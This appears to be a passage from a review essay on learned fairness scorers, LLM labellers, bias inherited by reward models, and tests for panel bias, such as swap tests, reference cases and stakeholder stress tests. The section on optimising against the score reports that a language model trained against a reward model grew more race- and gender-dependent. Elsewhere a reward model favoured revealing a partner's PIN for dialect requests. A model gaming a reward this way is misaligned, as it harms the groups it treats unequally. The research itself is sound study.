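Hall and colleagues tested the scorer on three tasks outside BBQ without retraining it. They measured the equal opportunity gap, which is the difference in true positive rates, and the equalized odds gap, which adds the difference in false positive rates.

| Task | Groups | Reported change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending (COMPAS) | Black and white defendants | False positive gap 25–75% smaller | About the same |
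| Moderating online comments (Civil Comments) | Comments mentioning different religions or sexual orientations | Gaps up to 40% smaller | About 4 points higher |
| Predicting occupation from a biography (Bias in Bios) | Men and women | Gap more than 20% smaller | No significant loss |

These are improvements over a single chain or a majority vote. The largest absolute change was for comments about Christians and Muslims, where the equalized odds gap started above 60 percentage points and fell by more than ten points. Majority voting alone had widened that gap. Simply instructing the model to avoid biased reasoning narrowed some gaps but reduced accuracy a lot.

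The exception came when Mistral 7B replaced Llama as the reasoning model. On COMPAS, the scorer left a larger equal opportunity gap than a majority vote did. It still narrowed the equalized odds gap, because it brought false positive rates closer together by more than it moved true positive rates apart. Accuracy rose by more than 10%. On the biographies, the scorer cut the gender gap by about a third.

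For Mistral, the researchers set the temperature to 0.01, where a chain that scores 0.05 above another gets 148 times its weight. Voting at this temperature is close to picking the single highest-scoring chain, so the Mistral results are weak evidence of how weighted voting performs at 0.2. In the Llama tests, lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 narrowed the gaps on all three tasks. Lowering it to 0.01 helped further on COMPAS and the biographies, but not on the comments.

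The model card lists high-stakes decisions as outside the scorer's intended use, although two of the tests concern criminal justice and job screening.

### Labels for steps and labels for whole chains

The researchers also trained scorers on other labels. BBQ's answer key shows whether a chain reached the right conclusion, so it provides a label for the whole chain without extra annotation. To train a step scorer on these labels, they copied each chain's label to all of its steps. To get chain labels from GPT-4o-mini, they counted a chain as biased if any of its steps was labelled biased.

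| Source of labels | What the scorer rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Each step | The main model, and the only one to narrow gaps consistently |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole chain | Similar on COMPAS, but gaps more than 10 points larger on comments |
| BBQ answer key | Each step | Narrowed gaps less |
| BBQ answer key | Whole chain | Widened both gaps on COMPAS |
| None (untrained model, asked for a score) | Each step | Less fair and less accurate |

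Copying a chain's label to each of its steps marks harmless steps as biased whenever the conclusion was wrong, which probably explains the weaker result in the third row. This fits the earlier advice to have a panel rate discrimination itself rather than the overall verdict.

The experiment doesn't show whether training a scorer works better than asking the labeller, GPT-4o-mini, directly, because the untrained model in the last row was the small Llama model. It also doesn't show how many labels a similar project needs, because no one trained a scorer on human labels or on fewer than the full 255,000.

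### What the labels recorded

To check the labels, three of the researchers each labelled 100 steps themselves. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 75% of the time on average, and they agreed with each other 88% of the time. Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but most steps are unbiased, so two labellers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

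Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.61 between the humans but only 0.23 between GPT-4o-mini and a human. Between GPT-4o-mini and one of the three humans, it was 0.07.

The human figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.69, as expected if people call roughly 80% of steps unbiased. A program that always answered "unbiased" would then match the humans about 80% of the time, so GPT-4o-mini's 75% agreement is no evidence that its labels are good. The 80% estimate is rough because it relies on averages over pairs of people. GPT-4o-mini's labels clearly contained some information, since the scorer trained on them narrowed most gaps, whereas labels that were all "unbiased" would be useless for training.

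The disagreements followed some patterns. GPT-4o-mini flagged steps that merely repeated a group name from the question, and it called some incoherent steps biased. It missed implicit bias and accepted invented details that fit a stereotype, such as caregiving roles the question never mentioned.

The trained scorer did not penalise every mention of race. It gave 0.97 to a step saying that age, race and sex are neutral factors in predicting reoffending. It had more trouble distinguishing the roles a statement can play in an argument. Hall and colleagues show one chain that cites research on African-American reoffending, then rates the defendant low risk on other grounds, and another that uses the demographic information in its assessment and concludes "high risk". They scored 0.7443 and 0.7450 respectively.

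At a temperature of 0.2, this difference changes the weights by less than half a percent. The five step scores printed for the second chain average 0.743, which would reverse the order. The real failure is therefore that the scorer gave the two chains nearly the same score. The first chain is also less clear-cut than the researchers suggest, because a later step, which the scorer gave 0.87, still lists the defendant's race among its considerations.

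The three people who checked the labels also wrote the study, and the data are in English and reflect American society. Their agreement shows that they understood "biased" in the same way, but people who have been refused bail or a job might understand it differently.

### A test on newer reasoning

Hall and colleagues presented the work at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, but the GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral models they used all date from 2024. In *BiasTrace*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tried the released scorer on reasoning that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, produced for 500 COMPAS cases. They calculated how much each prediction contributed to the gap in error rates between black and white defendants, and checked whether different bias scores picked out the cases that contributed most. The other scores in the table came from prompting a large language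 model, DeepSeek-V3.2, without any training.

| Bias score | Correlation with contribution to the gap | Share of the top 20% of cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Reward Model | 0.01 | 17% |
| DeepSeek, yes or no | 0.30 | 57% |
| DeepSeek, scale from 0 to 5 | 0.32 | 49% |
| DeepSeek with the BiasTrace instructions | 0.38 | 62% |

Choosing cases at random would find about 20% of the top fifth, so the trained scorer did no better than chance.

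One weakness of the test is that a case contributes to the gap whenever GPT-OSS predicts reoffending, even if the prediction is correct and the reasoning is sound. A perfect detector of biased reasoning might therefore correlate only weakly with the gap. Ramineni and colleagues also didn't repeat the weighted vote, so their result doesn't contradict the improvements on Llama's reasoning. But a team with access to a strong language model would have little reason to choose the older scorer, except that a one-billion-parameter model takes much less compute to run.

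Ramineni and colleagues also question GPT-4o-mini's criteria. They analysed 125,487 reasoning chains from two Qwen3 models on BBQ to see which reasoning patterns predicted wrong answers that matched a stereotype. The strongest predictor was overthinking, where a chain keeps returning to the same options. Unsupported assumptions about a group had no significant effect overall, though they did have one in questions with too little information. A scorer that detects stereotyped language would miss much of this. However, overthinking can't explain why the scorer did so poorly on GPT-OSS's COMPAS reasoning, because GPT-OSS showed none.

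They also set a stricter standard for labels. They criticise earlier work, including that of Hall and colleagues, for relying on labels with a kappa below 0.3, and they dropped two of their own labels for the same reason. With their instructions, DeepSeek then screened eight chains for each of 1,100 BBQ questions, and only the chains it passed counted in the vote. The share of stereotyped answers fell for all four models tested, for example from 12.4% to 7.4% for Llama 3 8B, while accuracy rose. They had developed the instructions on BBQ, so this is an easier test than the COMPAS one.

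### Graded scores from comparisons

A scorer from June 2026 comes closer to a learned predicate because its labels are graded. For *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) collected 2,930 sentences from BBQ and two other bias benchmarks and arranged them in 9,000 overlapping sets of four. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet took turns choosing the most and least biased sentence in each set. The researchers used a statistical procedure to convert these choices into a value between 0 and 1 for each sentence, then trained a network with only 0.1 billion parameters to predict these values by minimising squared error.

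The format would suit a human panel. Choosing the highest and lowest items in a set of four settles five of the six comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Each sentence appeared in about 12 sets. At that rate, a panel could place fifty cases on a scale using 150 sets, whereas comparing every pair separately would take 1,225 comparisons. As with other comparison methods, the panel would still have to rate a few cases directly to fix the ends of the scale.

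Reddy and colleagues checked their scorer on 1,000 texts against the "identity attack" ratings of Perspective, an automated tool for detecting abusive comments. The rank correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the next best scorer, which other researchers had trained on human labels. Perspective is itself a trained model, so the correlation measures agreement between two programs.

They then used the scores to train Phi-2, a small language model. Its share of correct answers to ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 27.5% to 31.2%. Training with the human-labelled scorer gave 31.0%, and Reddy and colleagues conclude that labels from several language models work as well as human ones. But the two scorers were also trained on different sentences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who did the labelling. With Llama 3.2 in place of Phi-2, every training method they tried lowered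 the BBQ score.

In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) aim to make a general reward model treat groups equally, not to score fairness.

### Judges that report a direction

Other work uses language models as judges without training a scorer. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini rate bias in long texts from 1 to 4, but counted 3 and 4 as stereotypical and discarded the rest of the scale.

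*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses three categories instead of a graded scale. Its benchmark presents two candidates with identical qualifications, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalised group, and asks a language model who is likely to be chosen or who should be chosen. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges whether the response favours the first, the second or neither. The researchers argue that a severity score would hide which candidate benefited, because it would be high for favouring either one.

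On 720 responses, Claude's labels matched a human annotator's 98.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.978, and they matched GPT-5.6-sol's on 99.2% of a similar sample. This is far better than GPT-4o-mini's 75%, but the task is much easier because Claude only has to identify which of two people got the better outcome, while GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether an argument was biased. High agreement on who got the better outcome doesn't show that a judge could rate how serious the discrimination is.

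The direction also doesn't determine whether a choice was wrong. Bhargava and colleagues take equal treatment as their standard but acknowledge that supporters of affirmative action may want the marginalised candidate chosen when qualifications are equal. They also found that all six models they tested favoured the first candidate when forced to choose between identical ones. Anyone who collects comparisons from a language model should therefore show it each pair in both orders.

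## How the panel's biases enter the model, and how to test for them

A model that predicts a panel's ratings well will also reproduce the panel's prejudices. Suppose a team collects cases in which groups A and B fare equally badly, and the correct truth value for discrimination is 0.5 in every case. The panel rates the cases about group B correctly but under-reports discrimination against group A by 0.2, so its average rating for the cases about group A is 0.3.

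### What the model learns from a biased panel

A model trained to minimize squared error learns the panel's average rating, so it returns 0.3 for group A's cases, which is wrong by 0.2. Collecting more answers doesn't correct this error, because they only bring the model closer to 0.3. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, sixteen ratings put the average within about 0.1 of 0.3, and 1,600 put it within about 0.01.

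Held-out answers don't reveal the error either, because they come from the same panel and also average 0.3. Yet if s is 0.6, the error changes the verdict. Łukasiewicz logic gives a group bias of 0.1 with the right value but 0 with the learned one, so the system counts as completely fair to group A.

Hiding the group from the model spreads the panel's error to both groups. If half the cases concern each group and no other input distinguishes them, the model learns the overall average, 0.4, for both. It now understates discrimination against group B as well, although the panel judged those cases correctly. This is hard to detect from the held-out answers because the typical (root-mean-square) distance between a rating and the prediction rises only from 0.20 to 0.22, which looks like ordinary disagreement.

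### How the bias gets in

Bias enters the model most simply through prejudiced answers, as in the calculation. *Data Bias Management* (2023) gives an example from fact-checking, where raters who vote Republican judged statements by Republican politicians to be more truthful than other raters did, and raters who vote Democratic did the same for Democratic politicians. A panel with equal numbers from both parties might cancel out these biases, but a prejudice that most people share against a small group has no opposing prejudice to cancel it.

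A skewed panel can do the same damage even if every member is sincere and careful. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that if a model learns from a majority and a minority, minimising overall error makes it fit the majority and ignore the minority. If 90 people rate a case at 0.3 and 10 rate it at 0.7, a model trained on squared error learns 0.34, and one trained on absolute error learns 0.3.

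One response is sortition, or drawing a representative panel by lot. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies it to PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models that also records who the raters were. Public data sets of people's preferences rarely include this information about raters, so a team that wants to use sortition has to collect it from the start. A representative panel of 100 would also have only about 5 members from a group that makes up 5% of the population. To find out how badly a system treats that group, it makes sense to recruit more of its members than their share and report their ratings separately.

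The choice of inputs also affects which biases the network can learn. Since prule and cv are the same whichever group is worse off, the network that Krasanakis and Papadopoulos trained on them can't learn to take one group's treatment less seriously than another's. But it also can't learn a distinction that the panel may have good reasons to make. Some members might consider a ten-point gap worse when it affects people long excluded from a trade than when it affects the people who dominate it. A network given the direction of the gap could learn this view or a prejudice, and we couldn't tell which from the ratings alone.

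Removing the group from the inputs works only if no other input predicts it. Suppose the cards in the opening example also name an industry, and group A accounts for 80% of the cases in industry X and 20% in industry Y. A model given the industry but not the group learns 0.34 for X and 0.46 for Y, so 0.12 of the original difference of 0.20 remains.

People use such proxies too. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) cites research on college admissions committees whose members could not see applicants' sensitive attributes but unconsciously inferred them and discriminated against minority students. Ratings may therefore depend on the group even when the card doesn't mention it.

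Bias can enter by the last route only if the team starts from a pretrained language model, for instance to read written descriptions of cases. Hall and colleagues built their fairness scorer this way, and it could inherit biases from the underlying Llama model as well as the labeller's errors. A small network that starts from random weights and takes two numbers as input has no pretraining biases to inherit.

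Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied this route in ten reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and the others on Meta's Llama. They ranked possible answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", by score. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. On positively worded prompts, the Llama-based models also ranked words about fairness higher. The underlying language models already differed in the same way on achievement and relationships.

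Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings. They varied the amount of data and used two separate sets of preferences, one with about 77,000 entries, and found the difference "surprisingly durable". A panel's few hundred answers are unlikely to remove a leaning that survived this much training, although ranking single words is a very different task from rating a hiring gap. A team can check for such a leaning by training the same predicate on two different base models and comparing the outputs.

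### Evidence from reward models

Reward models offer the best evidence on inherited bias because developers usually train them on people's choices between two responses. But these models learn to predict which response people prefer, not how much discrimination a case involves.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used two rule-based programs to convert them from mainstream English. Every model then picked the better answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, but scored the answer that gave a PIN higher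 when the same request was in African American Language.

All 17 models also gave the converted answers lower scores on average. Awkward writing may explain part of this, since speakers of the dialect rated one conversion program's output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs in which people wrote or translated both versions, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher and nine scored African American Language higher. But most of these texts were social media posts without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so this test is also inconclusive.

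Dialect can't affect a learned E whose only inputs are acceptance rates, but it could affect a model that takes complaints or panel members' comments as input. Mire and colleagues' approach is useful in either case because they compared accuracy as well as average scores. A learned predicate could give two groups' cases the same average value and still be much less accurate for one group.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) asked whose opinions seven reward models match. The main comparison used 60 demographic groups' answers to 493 US survey questions. Elle converted each model's scores for the answer options into shares that add up to 1, then measured how far these were from the share of each group that chose each option. On a second data set, the models' match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

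The quality of the match depended mostly on the model, but the models tended to match the same groups better, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The correlation was weaker among ethnic groups, at 0.3. The models best matched people from the American South who had less formal education. Elle also tried telling the models which group to answer for, but most of them matched better without this instruction.

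Elle stresses that opinion questions have no correct answers, so a poor fit shows whose views a model leaves out, not that the model is mistaken. These models were also not trained to predict survey answers. A learned E is meant to predict ratings, so a poor fit with part of the panel is a more serious fault. The team can make the same comparison for E if the model predicts a distribution of ratings and the raters' groups are known.

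The clearest evidence comes from *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described a white or a Black person, or a man or a woman, and used pairs where this should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 scored each response under both versions. The researchers kept only responses that could stay word for word the same under both prompts, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt.

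| | White compared with Black | Male compared with female |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons in which the white or male prompt got the higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average advantage of the white or male prompt | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| The same, for responses written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| The same, for responses written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

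Demir and colleagues split the advantage into two parts. One is a constant preference of about 0.24 for the white or male prompt. The other is a bonus of about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender that a response gets under the prompt it was written for.

The constant part does no harm in ordinary use, because reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The usual training methods also compare responses only within a prompt, so adding a constant to every score under one prompt changes nothing. A constant shift would matter a great deal for E, because the fairness formula uses the value itself. If a learned predicate returned values 0.1 lower whenever a case named women, the whole 0.1 could pass into group bias.

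### Swapping the group

The same test works for a learned predicate. In a swap test, the team changes only the group named in a case and checks whether the output changes. In the opening example, the model that takes the group as an input returns 0.3 when group A is worse off and 0.5 when group B is, so it fails the test with a difference of 0.2. To decide how large a difference counts as a failure, the team can retrain the model from several random starting points. If retraining alone moves the output by 0.05, a difference of 0.03 between the groups may come from the random starting point.

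A network that sees only prule and cv can't fail the swap test, because the swap leaves its inputs unchanged. The model that learned 0.4 for both groups also passes, although it is wrong about both. Swapping the group's name doesn't test for proxies either. The program that Demir and colleagues use for swaps changes words such as "woman" and "he" but not people's names or other indirect hints. A team should therefore also swap details that correlate with group membership, such as the industry in the earlier example.

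However, a failure may be legitimate. Demir and colleagues used a language model to sort 2,582 pairs of prompts under a policy they had developed with experts. The group should make no difference to the answer in 1,737 pairs. It should make a difference in 379, as when someone asks for notable female filmmakers, and either approach is acceptable in the other 466. They acknowledge that such labels are contestable. For E, the panel should decide which swaps should leave the rating unchanged before anyone sees the model's outputs, because a difference is easy to justify afterwards.

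### Training on separate panels

Besides running a swap test, which changes the people in the case, the team can train a separate model on each rater group's answers and compare the models' outputs for the same cases.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses from a language model on five qualities, including toxicity and stereotypical bias, and all the material concerned gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. (These figures come from a statistical model of the odds of giving a higher rating, so they probably don't mean that men's average ratings were lower by that much.)

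The researchers then fine-tuned language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. The models trained on women's ratings improved by 3.4 percentage points more on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, the models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 points better than those trained on conservatives'. These models wrote text rather than returning truth values, but the result shows that differences between panels can persist after training.

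A difference between models trained on two panels doesn't show which panel was right, or that the members of each group thought alike. Agreement on toxicity within each group was only between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A team therefore needs to know how much two randomly chosen panels would differ. It can divide all the raters into random halves, train a model on each half, and repeat this a hundred times. If the models for women and men differ by 0.15 on average, and the models for the random halves differ that much in only two of the hundred tries, the raters' gender probably matters.

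If the team has too few answers to train separate models, it can give one model the rater's identity as an extra input. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reports that this improved predictions on three language data sets, so the answers depended partly on who wrote the examples. The paper recommends that test sets include examples from people who did not contribute to the training data.

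New people can still share the old panel's bias. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019) compares skin-tone labels that its researchers and online workers gave to people in street photographs. The workers placed 22% of people in the darker category and the researchers 20.5%, on different sets of photographs. The paper treats this as a sign of precision but notes that it doesn't rule out a bias common to both groups.

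### Reference cases and the meaning of the question

To find a bias that every panel shares, the team needs cases whose values it has settled by other means. Before the team collects any ratings, people with opposing interests could agree on a few reference cases. For example, they might agree that a firm with equal rates and equally qualified applicants scores 0, and that a particular gap scores 0.5 whichever group it affects. The team then mixes these cases with the others and compares the panel's ratings and the model's outputs with the agreed values. Sixteen ratings per case are enough to detect an error of 0.2.

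The table shows how this compares with the other tests when the agreed value is 0.5 for both groups.

| What went wrong | Output for A | Output for B | Held-out answers | Swap test | Reference cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel under-reports for A, and the model sees the group | 0.3 | 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Panel under-reports for A, and the model can't see the group | 0.4 | 0.4 | Looks like noise | Pass | Fail |
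| Panel under-reports for both groups | 0.3 | 0.3 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Reference cases catch all three faults, but they are the hardest to agree on. Almost everyone will accept cases at 0 and 1, but a bias may appear only in the middle of the scale, where people disagree most.

An unexpected rating may also mean that people understood the question differently. Ali and colleagues gave their participants definitions of all five qualities and had a native speaker check the German translation. These precautions make the wording equivalent, but people from different groups may still use the same words differently.

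Researchers who design psychological tests check whether a question means different things to different groups by comparing people who give similar answers overall. Suppose each panel member rates ten cases, one of which concerns part-time workers. The team compares how younger and older members with the same average rating on the other nine cases rate this one. If the younger members rate it at 0.6 and the older ones at 0.3, the case probably means something different to each group. Perhaps the older members assume that part-time workers chose their hours. The team can then reword the card or leave the case out of the training data.

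This method can't detect a difference between groups that affects every case. If one group rates everything 0.1 higher, its members may see more discrimination, or they may give higher numbers for the same judgement. If they also rate the reference cases, whose scores are already agreed, 0.1 too high, they are probably using the scale differently, and the team can adjust for that. Reliable comparisons usually take hundreds of respondents, so with a small panel it is more practical to ask a few people from each group to explain in their own words what they were rating.

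### Tests that stakeholders write

All these tests leave the choice of cases to the team. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) propose that activists, journalists, ethics teams and individuals each collect their own "stress tests", sets of real examples that reflect their interests. Each test would have a fixed pass mark and could consist of a single example. They want everyone who claims that a system is fair to answer "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?"

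Lopez-Paz and colleagues have classifiers in mind, for which the pass mark would normally be a level of accuracy. For a learned predicate, a disability organisation could submit ten hiring cases with the values its members consider right, and require an average error of at most 0.1. If the members rate these cases at about 0.7 and the model returns 0.3, the model fails, and the team learns which cases to discuss.

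The proposal includes some protection against cheating. Stakeholders can keep their examples secret from the people who train the system and report only whether it passed, so that nobody can train it on the test. The provider cryptographically signs its predictions, which ties them to one version of the model, so it can't secretly replace the model after a complaint. Stakeholders could also cheat by inventing examples that any system would fail. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest treating this like false testimony, which would work in court but is unlikely to work in a voluntary project.

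They don't combine the results into a single score, because they think this would cut short the discussion between stakeholders. This is sensible for E, since some tests can't be passed together. If an employers' association wants a value of at most 0.4 for a case and a union wants at least 0.6, every possible model fails one of the two tests because the stakeholders disagree, not because the model is defective.

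### What happens when developers optimise against the score

A predicate that is accurate enough for measuring systems may not be accurate enough for improving them. Suppose a developer tries many versions of a hiring program, all with a true discrimination value of 0.40, and keeps the one with the lowest score. If the learned predicate's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest score will be about 0.25 among 10 versions, 0.15 among 100 and 0.08 among 1,000. Discrimination has not changed; the developer has only found the version whose discrimination the predicate underestimates most. A program that adjusts its own settings to lower the score searches far more thoroughly than this developer does.

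If the panel underrates discrimination against one group, a developer looking for the lowest score will tend to pick versions that harm that group. Suppose one version has a true discrimination score of 0.4, against group B, and another has a true score of 0.5, against group A. A model that scores discrimination against group A 0.2 too low gives them 0.4 and 0.3. The developer therefore picks the second version, which discriminates more and moves the harm to group A.

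Demir and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a language model to get high scores from the reward model. They began with a model that treated both versions of a prompt almost alike but wasn't very helpful. After 1,000 training steps it was more helpful, but its yes-or-no decisions depended more on the person's race or gender, and its written answers differed more in substance and tone. The likely cause is the bonus for responses that suit their own prompt, which rewards the model for writing differently for different groups.

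The researchers tried four ways to prevent this. All four slowed the growth of the bias, but none stopped it. The most successful method swaps words such as "she" and "he", then compares the responses written for both groups under the same prompt, so that the reward model's preference for one prompt cancels out.

A team that wants to optimise against a learned E should therefore have people rate the final version of the system. If the model's score is 0.15 and the panel's is 0.40, the developer has exploited the model's errors. But ratings from the original panel can't reveal that panel's bias, so the team also needs reference cases or a stress test that the developer has never seen.

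### Whether a panel can be biased at all

One alternative is a fixed formula such as cv, which gives the same answer whoever is on the panel. Defenders of learned predicates reply that somebody had to choose the formula. For the hiring firm, cv gives 0.10 and 1 − prule gives 0.25, and there is no mathematical basis for deciding which figure correctly measures the discrimination.

The dispute over COMPAS shows how much the choice of fairness measure can matter. As Lopez-Paz and colleagues recount, ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. The developer answered that the tool satisfied a different measure, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in each group. They add that tossing a coin in every case would satisfy a third measure, equal outcomes for all groups, and would plainly be unjust.

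The reply is right that formulas are not neutral, but a formula's judgement is easier to inspect. Anyone can work out that cv treats the gap between 3% and 4% as a tenth of the gap between 30% and 40%, and can object to that. A network may contain an equally questionable judgement that nobody finds until a test happens to reveal it. The reply therefore justifies considering a learned predicate, but the team still needs to test it.

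A more basic objection is that the word "bias" presupposes a right value. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* describes labels as biased when they diverge from an "ideal distribution", but for discrimination nobody can observe that ideal. The opening calculation assumed that the right value was 0.5. If the right value is instead whatever the people affected say it is, a panel that says 0.3 can't be wrong, and "under-reporting" only means that somebody else would have given a higher number.

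This objection is strong against any claim to have produced an unbiased predicate. It is weaker against the tests, because several of them use only standards that the panel itself accepts. If the members agree that the group named should make no difference, but their ratings change when the group does, they have broken their own rule. Testers also don't need a theory of justice to find out whether two groups understood a question differently, or whether a developer lowered the score without changing how the panel rates the system.

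Other tests need an outside standard. When women rate a gap at 0.6 and men rate it at 0.4, the numbers don't show who is biased. The women may recognise something the men have never had to notice. But having a stake can also distort a judgement, as when people find a system fairer because it decided in their favour. It would be more accurate to report that the panels differ by 0.2 than to call either biased. The choice between them is best left to someone who can be held responsible for it.

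In areas such as hiring and credit, anti-discrimination law can limit that choice. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect that where such law applies, a failed stress test could serve as evidence of unlawful discrimination. A court would then judge the system by the legal standard, even if the panel disagreed with that standard.
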